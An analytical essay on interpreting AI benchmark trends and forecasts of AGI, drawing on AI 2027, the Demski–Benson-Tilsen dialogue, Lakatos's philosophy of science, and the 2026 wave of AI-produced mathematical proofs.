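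In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them (82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark), the hidden tests rejected correct solutions, for example because they required details of the original fix that the request had not mentioned. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI audited tasks that models struggled with. A model that solved every task correctly in its own way could still fail all 82 and score 84%. A model that had seen the original fixes in training could score higher by reproducing those details, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore be evidence of better memory.

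Most benchmarks have never had such an audit. In 2025, a team of 29 reviewers led from the University of Oxford assessed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Most of the papers defined the ability they were meant to measure, but researchers disagree about nearly half of those definitions. Only 16% of the benchmarks included a statistical test for comparing models.

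Without such a test, readers may mistake luck for progress. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500)). The difference between two such models' scores has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so a new model that beats the old record by 2 points may be no better. Researchers can narrow this uncertainty by comparing the models task by task, since both faced the same 500, but this requires the individual results as well as the totals.

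## What a run of gains lets us predict

Even a gain too large to be luck is evidence only about the system that made it. To predict when AI will reach a goal, forecasters have to assume that gains will continue and that what they measured leads to the goal. In early 2025, the forecaster Eli Lifland set out one of the more careful versions of this reasoning, which he called the "benchmarks + gaps" argument. He also co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario published that April in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. Its *Timelines Forecast* uses a fuller version of the same method.

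### From a benchmark to a date

Lifland's argument has five steps:

1. Choose an endpoint. He chose AI that would make progress in AI algorithms about five times as fast as it would be without any AI newer than 2024.
2. Find the benchmark closest to that endpoint and extend its trend to saturation. He used RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering tasks, and saw roughly a 50% chance of saturation by the end of 2025.
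3. List what still separates a system that saturates the benchmark from the endpoint. His main gaps were longer tasks, work with poor feedback, large bodies of code, and the need to be much cheaper or faster than people.
4. Estimate how long each gap will take to close, allowing for more computing power and for help from the AI systems of the time. He thought the endpoint quite plausible by the end of 2028.
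5. Add the time from there to AGI, perhaps a year or so if progress really has become that fast.

He called step 4 the most important but said he was very unsure of it, because there was little data on how fast such gaps close. The method is still better than reading a date off a graph, because it gives others a list to dispute in place of an unstated assumption that nothing else hard is missing.

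Step 2 is harder than it looks because the forecaster has to guess where scores will level off. RE-Bench gives 0 for the code a participant starts with and 1 for a good expert solution. AI 2027's team took 1.5 as the level of the best human, according to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. In an invented example, the best score, s, was 0.25 a year ago and is 0.5 today, and it follows an S-shaped curve with a maximum of L, on which s/(L − s) grows by the same factor every year. Given a guess for L, the forecaster can work out when s will reach 1.5.

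| Assumed maximum L | Years until the score reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 1.4 | never |

All four curves fit the two readings perfectly. More readings would help, but readings from the lower part of a curve give little information about its top. AI 2027's team agreed that their maximum was a guess and defended it as better than fitting no curve. They also accepted that their saturation dates didn't fit well with their own time horizon trend, and that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model.

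*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* roughly accepts the saturation date for RE-Bench but questions what comes after it. The goal in AI 2027 is a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* argues that a system might saturate RE-Bench and still be very far from this goal. METR's first results on RE-Bench, from 2024, give a reason to take this argument seriously. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

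The list of gaps may also be too short. *Comments on AI 2027* includes the objection that people judge badly which capabilities a task requires, so they discover more gaps once they have passed the ones they listed. It replies that with earlier benchmarks it was usually clearer that solving them would come nowhere near superhuman coding or AGI, but concedes that chess is a warning. Suppose each of four listed gaps has an 80% chance of closing within three years, independently of the others. The chance that all four close in that time is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Two more such gaps would lower it to 26%.

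Abram Demski addressed a similar objection in his 2025 dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. A participant in their live debate had compared AI's shortcomings to whack-a-mole, where another mole always comes up. Demski answered that AI developers get unlimited retries, so they can keep hitting moles until none are left. This is a good reason to expect them to close gaps nobody has listed, but we can't use it to predict how long that will take.

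### What gets measured gets improved

A programmer who used language models at work replied to Lifland with a more basic objection. The gaps on Lifland's list are skills that nobody can measure well, since otherwise they would be benchmarks. Developers optimize for whatever they can measure, and they improve it so fast partly because they get quick numerical feedback. So a forecaster who expects the gaps to close as fast as benchmark scores rise will be too optimistic.

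The programmer's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. It would have beaten the programmer in a coding contest, but it could not do the programmer's job for a single day without constant guidance. It lacked abilities that were hard to define, such as seeing what matters in a messy situation and asking a question when a request was unclear.

In *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, a commenter who appears to work at Google DeepMind supports part of this. The commenter writes that the company tries to keep test items out of training but does work to raise its scores on notable benchmarks, and that most benchmarks predict usefulness less well than they used to. The commenter considered tests of agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, an exception for the time being.

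Naghashyar, Lehman and Norvig worry that the same habit may distort research as well as forecasts. If researchers pursue only the progress they can measure, they may abandon ideas that don't raise current scores before those ideas become useful.

How much the objection weakens a forecast depends on how much gains in measured skills carry over to unmeasured ones. If measured skills gain 30 points a year and an unmeasured skill is 60 points short, the gap closes in two years when the unmeasured skill improves just as fast, four years when it improves half as fast, and twenty when it improves a tenth as fast. The benchmark trend is the same in all three cases because the benchmark doesn't measure that skill.

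A gap can also become a benchmark. Task length was the first gap on Lifland's list, and in March 2025 METR published its time horizon chart, which gave developers a number to watch. That number then rose quickly, which fits the programmer's argument but also shows that a gap may not stay unmeasured for long.

The best evidence on the objection comes from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research (SWE stands for software engineering). Its author had expected AI systems to manage software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's suite if the work was easy and cheap to check and needed few new ideas. By March 2026 the author had raised that estimate to about twenty times. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of about 12 hours, and twenty times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks. These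 figures are for a 50% success rate, and the author thought the tasks would have to be far shorter for a 90% rate.

An AI system does so well on these tasks because it can write a set of tests, which expose most of its mistakes, and then revise its program until it passes. Developers can also train models on such tasks, but Redwood Research thinks the system's ability to check its own work as it goes is the larger advantage. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* similarly finds that AI seems able to do some software tasks that may take people weeks, and attributes this to the tasks' very precise specifications. Epoch AI suspects that the hardest such projects are still out of reach.

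Meanwhile, taste and judgment were improving much more slowly, in the Redwood author's experience. So the programmer was right that gains would be uneven, and they were more uneven than the author had expected. But the author still roughly doubled the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%, partly because AI could now do tasks that had seemed out of reach for the time being. The author also thought that this strong performance might speed up research even if the other skills lagged. These are one researcher's estimates, and the author calls them unstable, but they show that someone can accept the measurability objection and still come to expect automation sooner.

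### Horses and a rising dam

Benson-Tilsen and Demski argued about the trend itself. Benson-Tilsen thought people who confidently expect AGI soon were leaving out a step. They see AI doing more and more tasks and conclude that current research will soon produce systems that succeed at truly novel ones. He asked, "What justifies this induction?"

Demski offered a rough trend in writing ability, from elementary-school level with GPT-1 in 2018 to undergraduate level with GPT-4 in 2023 and graduate level with Claude 3 Opus in 2024. He called the extrapolation naive but not obviously wrong. In his analogy, two people watch water rise behind a dam. The level has grown exponentially for a long time, but it used to be under an inch and is now several feet. One worries that the dam will soon overflow. The other says the water has always risen exponentially and the top of the dam is very high.

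Benson-Tilsen answered with the example of someone who sees the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight, and concludes that a horse-drawn carriage will soon haul a skyscraper. Vehicles did become enormously more powerful, but only because people invented several other technologies. He expects AI to keep improving in the same way, through new ideas whose timing is hard to predict.

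The carriage analogy is a good argument against assuming that present methods will be enough, but a weaker one against extrapolating the trend, because someone who had extrapolated the power of vehicles in general, whatever pulled them, would have predicted fairly well. A weakness of the dam analogy is that both of Demski's observers can see the wall, whereas nobody knows how much ability AGI requires. Demski admitted that people disagreed even about the right way to measure the water level.

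Benson-Tilsen also replied within Demski's analogy that another dam stood upstream and people had just opened it fully, so the recent rise could not continue from that source. The source stood for human writing, which models had already learned from and developers could not tap a second time. Demski answered that the water from upstream might still be arriving, or that it might burst a second dam if models that had absorbed all published research could help people combine its ideas.

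Demski also accused Benson-Tilsen of "god-of-the-gaps" arguing, a term from theology for using God to explain whatever science has not yet explained. He worried that "creativity" could likewise come to mean whatever AI can't yet do. This is a fair complaint about anyone who revises the supposed limits of AI after each success, but Benson-Tilsen had stated some limits in advance. For example, he predicted that language models probably would not, in the next few years, match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. He later said he should have written 1,000 or 3,000 times.

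They also disagreed about why the chance of success should drop after 2030. Demski cited an estimate that the computing power used to train leading systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by more than 300,000, and he expected shortages of money and electricity long before then. If AGI had not arrived by about 2030, he expected slower progress and would have more reason to doubt the method. But he gave at most a 10% chance that more computing power alone would produce superintelligence by mid-2030, so most of his forecast depended on new ideas.

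Towards the end, he worked through what would have to happen before 2030 to start an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI. Major changes in training had come roughly once every two years, so he reasoned that developers would probably find only one or two more before they needed substantial help from AI. He then lowered his probability from about 50% to about 30%, though he and Benson-Tilsen had also used 60% at times. Benson-Tilsen's figure for AGI by 2030 was around 0.5% to 1%.

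### How much one more gain should count

Two people can watch the same score rise and reasonably change their minds by different amounts. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that little is missing between present methods and AGI. If so, another large gain this year has a 90% chance. If a lot is missing, a gain still has a 70% chance, because developers have plenty of money and many known ways to improve their systems. The gain arrives, and the probability that little is missing becomes

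(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.36.

If you had instead given the gain only a 30% chance when a lot is missing, the same gain would raise your probability to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.56.

Benson-Tilsen expected further gains either way, so he was consistent in learning little from them. Without a gain, someone with the 90% and 70% estimates would have had to lower the 30% to 12.5%. For that person, a stall is stronger evidence than a gain because it is more surprising.

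Ten gains might seem to settle the matter. If they were independent, with the same 90% and 70% odds each time, they would raise the probability from 30% to 84%. But ten benchmarks that test related skills usually rise together, because one new training method or one larger model lifts them all. When the correlation between any two measurements is ρ, n of them carry roughly as much information as

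n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. The probability would rise to 37%, barely more than after a single gain.

Gains in successive years can also share a cause. If rapidly growing budgets produced all of them, five good years are evidence that spending produces progress, but we can predict little from them about the years after budgets stop growing.

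### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could also bring AGI nearer without resembling it, by helping people do AI research. Lifland's endpoint describes this route, and Demski relied on it too. He thought the delay between having an idea and implementing it had long slowed AI research. A professor's plan for a thinking machine might take generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI could write the programs in weeks, people could test the ideas they had never had time to try, even if the AI had no original ideas.

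Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up the relevant research, but he thought it unlikely to more than double the pace. He argued that important ideas come from long struggle with a problem, and that a researcher with ten times as much spare time doesn't have ten times as many important ideas. He also doubted that the leading companies were working on the right problems. If they aren't, working faster would not help.

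One participant in Lifland's discussion suggested that AI might automate routine engineering and leave people the harder job of finding new approaches, which AGI could depend on. Lifland replied that making experiments easier to run would probably bring new approaches sooner as well. Another participant thought that researchers already had more ideas than computing power to test them, so faster programming might mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas.

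A formula known as Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI did half of the work instantly, research would go twice as fast. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* uses this reasoning in the slower of two scenarios from early 2025, where AI excels at neat, self-contained problems but only doubles the speed of the search for breakthroughs. To reach Lifland's factor of five, AI would have to do about 89% of the work, even if it worked ten times as fast as people.

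Faster research on algorithms also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because some progress comes from adding computing power. If algorithms and computing power each account for half of the usual pace, as Lifland roughly estimated, then algorithms that improve five times as fast make overall progress three times as fast.

Redwood Research found that the AI did much better at software engineering than at AI research. Using similar software to direct the AI, Redwood gave it two huge programming projects, on which it did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. On a difficult but easily checked AI research task, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and at choosing which to pursue. The comparison isn't exact, because other people had already optimised what the AI was trying to improve in the research task.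 Most AI research is also harder to check, because it needs expensive experiments or careful judgment. But Redwood noted that much current progress comes from fairly unexciting work, so very fast engineers with mediocre research taste could still speed it up a lot.

Forecasters can try to measure this effect directly. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, bases one of its newer methods on "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the people who use it. This avoids asking whether a benchmark resembles research, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved greatly since then,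 so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust self-reported gains.

The growth rate of Anthropic's capability index nearly doubled, as one would expect if AI were already helping substantially. More computing power or a run of good ideas could also have caused this, so we can't tell from the figure alone how much AI contributed.

### How the forecasts have fared

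Experts who distrusted benchmark trends have often predicted too little progress on the benchmarks themselves. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave it a 2.3% chance, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

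The slow scenario in *What Indicators Should We Watch* was closer on where AI's gains would come than on how large they would be. In that scenario, gains would stay on tasks with clear right answers, and Redwood's account partly supports this. Problems that take people more than a few hours would also be especially difficult for AI in that scenario, but METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 counts against this.

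One commenter on the 2025 dialogue, struck by how badly language models ran a simulated vending machine business, promised to reconsider the case for early AGI if time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours. METR's 12 hours seems to meet that condition. But Redwood thought that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, or 4 to 6 hours. On those figures, the models of February 2026 fell short. Redwood put the doubling time in 2025 at about three and a half months, and at that rate horizons on the company tasks would have passed 8 hours by early summer.

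AI 2027 erred in the other direction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that he and his co-authors tried to say what was most likely on the main questions, including timelines, and then had to add details they knew were individually unlikely. Grading the scenario on its overall pace is therefore fairer than grading it on its details. In the 2026 update, AI Futures judged that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

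The scenario puts the first superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70% to 90% of that pace, the wait would be about 26 to 33 months, which gives a date between roughly May 2027 and January 2028. This assumes the rest of the scenario slips in the same proportion. But its later stages depend on AI speeding up AI research much more than it has so far, and a good record on the early stages is little help in judging whether that will happen. AI Futures now gives a lower probability to a very fast takeoff, because developers have to train new models before they can benefit from better algorithms.

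## Tests for judging a new result

A forecast like AI 2027's takes years to check, but people have to decide what a new result means in the week it appears. Six questions help them decide, each with evidence that would count for or against calling the result a step toward the goal.

| Question | Evidence for a step | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Is the goal fixed, and can anyone state a route from this result to it? | A written definition of the goal and a list of the work still to do, hard parts included | The goal changes to suit the result, or the route is just "more of this" |
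| Does the mechanism behind the gain have work to do in the final system? | The final system would fail without it | It does a job the final system doesn't need |
| Is there a known ceiling? | The method has already passed the levels where people expected it to stop | A proof, a physical limit or a clear account of what the method lacks |
| Does the gain transfer to tasks nobody aimed at? | Scores also rise on new and different tasks | Only the target score rises |
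| Did the view that calls it a step predict it, and does it predict something further that could fail? | A surprising prediction came true, and the next one is on record | The explanation came after the event |
| Are the known missing pieces shrinking too? | Measured gains on the hardest remaining parts | Only the part that was already strong improves |

### Two controls from the history of flight

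The questions are of little use unless they rule out a known dead end and pass a known stepping stone. If the goal is sustained flight by a person, jumping higher can serve as the dead end and Otto Lilienthal's glides of the 1890s as the stepping stone.

| | Higher jumping | Lilienthal's glides |
|---|---|---|
| Route | None | Longer glides, then an engine |
| Mechanism | A push against the ground, which ends at take-off | Wings, which hold up the final machine |
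| Ceiling | About a metre | Steering by body weight fails on heavy machines |
| Transfer | To hurdling and basketball, but not to staying up | Other designers could use his lift measurements |
| Prediction | Better jumpers should begin to outlast free fall, and they don't | Curved wings should carry a person, and they did |
| Missing pieces | Lift and control stay where they were | Lift much better understood, control and a working engine still missing |

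Jumping fails on all six questions. The glides were a stepping stone, even though there was a limit to how far they could improve and they left two of the three main problems unsolved. So a result can be a stepping stone without doing well on all six questions, and counting passes would be a poor way to combine the answers.

Whether the mechanism behind a gain also contributes to the goal depends on how the mechanism is described. In 1979 the cyclist Bryan Allen pedalled an aircraft, the Gossamer Albatross, across the English Channel. The mechanism behind higher jumps contributed to that flight if it is described as "stronger legs", but not if it is described as "a harder push against the ground". Allen had to keep pedalling for nearly three hours, while a jumper's effort lasts well under a second, so jump height would have been a bad way to choose the pilot. It is safer to describe a mechanism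 as narrowly as the evidence allows.

Asking for a route from a result to the goal can also mislead. In 1910 nobody could have described a route from the vacuum tube to the computer, so the tube would have failed this test. The lack of a known route is a good reason to doubt someone who claims to know that a result is a step toward the goal, but only a weak reason to think that it isn't one.

### Neptune and Vulcan

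The question about prediction comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who wanted to distinguish good science from bad without requiring scientists to drop a theory at its first failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he judged whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims. Scientists may change the other assumptions, which form a protective belt around the core, when a prediction fails. For example, to predict a planet's position from Newton's laws, astronomers also have to assume which other bodies exist and how heavy they are. If the planet isn't where they predicted, they can revise those assumptions and keep the laws.

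A research programme is progressive if its new theories predict facts that no one would expect from rival programmes or common opinion, and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if it makes no such predictions or if they keep failing. Lakatos's example of success was the return of Halley's comet, which Edmond Halley predicted using Newton's theory. His example of failure was Marxism, because he said its followers explained each failed prediction afterwards.

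In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 applies the distinction to arguments about AI, using the discovery of Neptune as a model. Uranus had strayed from its calculated orbit. Astronomers kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. In 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune.

Urbain Le Verrier, who had made the calculation Galle used, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it near the Sun for decades without success, and in 1915 Albert Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. Vulcan was as reasonable a proposal as Neptune, because astronomers knew where to look and could fail to find it. Changing an assumption to protect a theory is acceptable if the change leads to a new prediction that could turn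 out to be false.

Enthusiasts and sceptics about AI can both fail by this standard. Suppose an enthusiast's hard core is the claim that present methods lead to AGI. The enthusiast might call a rising score a step toward AGI, blame a stalled score on a flawed benchmark, and explain a falling score as a worthwhile trade by the developers. Any of these explanations may be true, but someone who has one ready for every outcome hasn't predicted anything. Forecasting that scores will rise again next year hardly counts as a prediction either, because most sceptics expect that too.

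A sceptic can protect the opposite core just as easily. "AI can't do mathematics" becomes "it can do only contest problems, which have known answers", then "it can settle only obscure questions that nobody had tried", then "it settles famous ones without understanding them". This retreat is degenerating if the sceptic finds each limit only after AI has passed the last one, but progressive if the sceptic predicts the next limit, gives a reason for it, and is right when others expected AI to pass it.

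Enthusiasts and sceptics can both easily find support for their views if they choose the evidence after a model is launched. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of a striking gain on any one benchmark for reasons that have nothing to do with AGI. With 20 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one such gain is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An enthusiast will therefore usually have a gain to cite, and a sceptic who can pick from 20 kinds of embarrassing mistake has the same advantage.

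Lakatos also accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, as research on neural networks later did. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, nobody can use this standard to decide when to give up. People who make predictions about AI can partly answer this objection by attaching a date to them.

### When a goalpost may move

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports a friend's remark that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. It also cites Douglas Hofstadter's complaint that people dismiss a skill as mechanical as soon as a machine acquires it.

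The friend is probably right about 1995, but people then would have taken fluent talk as a sign of other abilities, such as remembering last week's conversation and learning a new job. They would have changed their minds when they found the machine had forgotten them overnight.

Moving a goalpost is legitimate when the old criterion was a proxy and a machine met it without having what the proxy stood for. The person who moves it should still explain what is missing and how to recognise it, apply the new criterion to people as well, and admit that they misjudged what the old task required.

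A student in gus1365199's seminar gave an example that meets these conditions. The student had friends they knew only through text online, and comparing them with AI companions revealed an unspoken assumption that friends would meet if one travelled near the other. Although AI prompted this criterion, it already applied to the student's human friends, so it wasn't an excuse. The student would have felt hurt if one of them had come nearby without getting in touch.

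The essay accepts the successive versions of ARC-AGI for a similar reason. Their designers named the abilities each version would test before models tried it. They also risked being wrong, and their expectation that AI would need far more exploration than people do was false.

The definition of a goal can have financial consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft has first use of OpenAI's technology in its products until OpenAI reaches AGI, and an independent panel of experts must verify any claim that it has. Scientific American has raised the question of how the panel will decide. The panel's independence protects against a biased verdict, but the experts could still disagree about what AGI means unless someone sets the criteria first.

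### Proposals for better milestones

In the days of GPT-4, a forum writer tried to work out criteria for choosing good AI milestones in advance. The writer proposed that a milestone should be clear, easy to evaluate and related to something important. It should measure the thing of interest instead of a proxy, and it should rule out degenerate solutions, which satisfy the wording but miss the point. For example, a program called Racter would have met the milestone "a computer writes a published book" in 1984, when a publisher brought out its book, which was mostly nonsense.

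The writer preferred to test AI on real work, such as handling a stated share of the open requests on public software projects, or cooking a meal in an unfamiliar house. People had often been too pessimistic about AI in artificial tasks and too optimistic about driverless cars, which suggests that artificial tasks are misleadingly easy. The writer admits that real work has its own problem as a test. If a model can handle 60% of new requests, developers will use it to clear those, and the requests still open will mostly be ones it can't handle. Its success rate on open requests then falls toward zero, although the model is no worse. Freezing the list would prevent this, but solutions to old requests may end up in training data.

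Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed a scale for AGI instead of a single threshold. He calls a system a "t-AGI" when it outperforms the majority of specialists at most kinds of mental work, with each specialist allowed a time t for the task. This is closer to general ability than METR's time horizon, which is based on software tasks, but covering so many kinds of task makes it much harder to measure.

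Mathematics offers a compromise because its problems can be both real and checkable. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wants standard sets of challenge problems so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies that publish only their successes. But more realistic problems can be harder to grade. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* presents attempts at research-level problems set by mathematicians and asks experts for feedback, because a long proof in ordinary prose can't be graded with an answer key.

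### What happened in mathematics in 2026

Suppose the goal is an automated research mathematician, a system that without human direction chooses worthwhile problems, solves them and explains the solutions well enough for others to build on. Proving statements that people supply is a narrower goal.

Patel's *Terence Tao*, an interview from March 2026, predates the year's largest results. Tao said that AI had helped to solve about 50 of some 1,100 problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that almost none of the 50 had much prior literature. In systematic studies, AI solved only 1% or 2% of the problems it tried. In a run with a fixed budget, it solved 2 of 68, or about 3%, a similar rate given the small sample.

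Tao compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any human, let loose in a dark mountain range with low walls and mile-high cliffs. They had reached the tops of the low walls, but they couldn't jump a little way, hold on, pull other people up and jump again. In his view, the tools either solved a problem or failed, and were very bad at partial progress.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had saturated Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the top tier of Epoch AI's benchmark of expert-level math problems. OpenAI says it expanded its tests on research problems because its existing mathematics benchmarks were saturated, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The unreleased model that produced them had been given about 4,000 problems, according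 to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results had versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure on 29 November.

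More claims followed, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The table draws on Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* for OpenAI's other results and on Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* for the Riemann hypothesis.

| Claim | Date in 2026 | Latest reported state of checking |
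|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem, on the motion of fluids (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean accepts a proof, but a Cambridge team found that it differs from the one in the paper |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | 719 remain; about 42% of main results have Lean versions |
| Kakeya conjecture, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | 26 October | The model's output is public, and experts are studying it |
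| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | 26 October | A committee is holding back the 1,147-page proof until it is convinced |
| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude) | 20 November | Several Lean checkers accept all 17 million lines |

A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is valid. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's core in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. But the statement a valid proof establishes may be unimportant or already proved.

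### Known ideas and a famous problem

The results make it look less likely that AI is limited to problems that standard techniques can solve. In March, Tao thought AI was very good at trying those techniques, but he had not seen it supply what was missing when they all failed. He said papers in the top journals usually get about 80% of the way with existing methods and need a new one for the rest. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, wondered how much mathematics you could settle by applying every known technique to every open problem. Tao replied that nobody had the data to answer that.

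One of OpenAI's October manuscripts contains an important result about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a proof of a weaker claim, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8.

If no zero has a real part above θ, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is wrong by at most about x^θ, ignoring constants and logarithms. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the error in the estimate could be around 10²¹ for θ = 7/8 or 10¹² for θ = 1/2. Mathematicians had not previously proved such a bound for any fixed θ below 1.

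kwnorton points out in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that this doesn't make the hypothesis 87.5% solved. One could equally say 25%, because θ had to fall from 1 to 1/2 and has reached 7/8. But Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who helped develop some of the techniques in the proof, says that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker one.

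Experts had expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the AI's proof needed none, and Dunn calls it a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". If there is a limit to what combining known ideas can prove, it is higher than most mathematicians believed. The proof doesn't show that AI can invent new concepts, but it slightly weakens the case that research mathematicians always need to invent them.

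The full proof in November might contain new concepts, but it is too long and rough for mathematicians to tell yet. It is also unclear how much Alpöge contributed, which matters if the goal is an automated mathematician. Mathematicians are still checking a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, an unaided person could prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, so solving it is weaker evidence of superhuman ability than it seemed.

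### Does mathematical ability transfer?

The gains clearly transferred within mathematics. Open problems have no published solutions to memorise, and OpenAI's results cover fields from number theory to mathematical physics. OpenAI used one fixed procedure for most of them, but not for the zeta result, and people edited one of the write-ups.

The rate of success is harder to judge. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives 9%, well above the 1% or 2% in Tao's account. But OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, a family may cover several problems, and nobody outside the company knows how hard the 4,000 were. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well.

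Several mathematicians also doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suspect that the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model could have favoured questions it was able to answer, which would make the 9% look better than it is. However, choosing questions is part of a research mathematician's job, so the model posing its own would also be progress on one of the missing pieces.

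The evidence outside mathematics is mixed. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. This hardly matters if the goal is an automated mathematician, but it matters a great deal if the goal is AGI. The same results can therefore be a long step toward the first goal and an uncertain step toward the second.

Few forecasters expected these results. Superforecasters had put the chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026 at 10%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these famous problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, and Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of it. The surprise counts against the view that AI would solve only easier problems, but it doesn't by itself support any particular alternative.

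Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That meets half of Lakatos's standard, which also requires a further prediction that could fail. If the proof reflects a general, nearly superhuman ability, similar systems should soon do very well at difficult work outside mathematics and code. Understanding AI describes another possibility, that AI solves the hardest mathematics problems but struggles to plan a wedding. The two views differ on tasks like wedding planning, so another theorem would do little to decide between them.

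### Handholds for other mathematicians

The handholds Tao described were the piece most clearly missing in March, and there has been some progress on them since. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that its model's May disproof of an Erdős conjecture has already inspired further work, though this is the company's own account. The quasi-Riemann proof is better evidence, because independent experts have worked through it and are now studying what follows from it.

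Many of the other papers are much less useful. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he had looked at cited other people's work better. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* mentions a wider doubt about whether others can build on such proofs.

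Tao pointed out in March that mathematicians often value solving a problem more than the answer, because they use problems to develop intuition and train people. But he also thought that an unreadable Lean proof could be valuable raw material. Every step in it is separate and exact, so people could remove parts, look for the steps that matter and ask other AI systems for a more elegant version. If this works on the 17 million lines, they may still turn out to be a stepping stone.

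Tao also complained that a model forgets its earlier work when a new session begins, and so gains no skill from the problem it has just solved. The number of theorems doesn't measure this. Testers could check it by giving a model a series of related problems and seeing whether it does better on the later ones when it can keep its earlier work.

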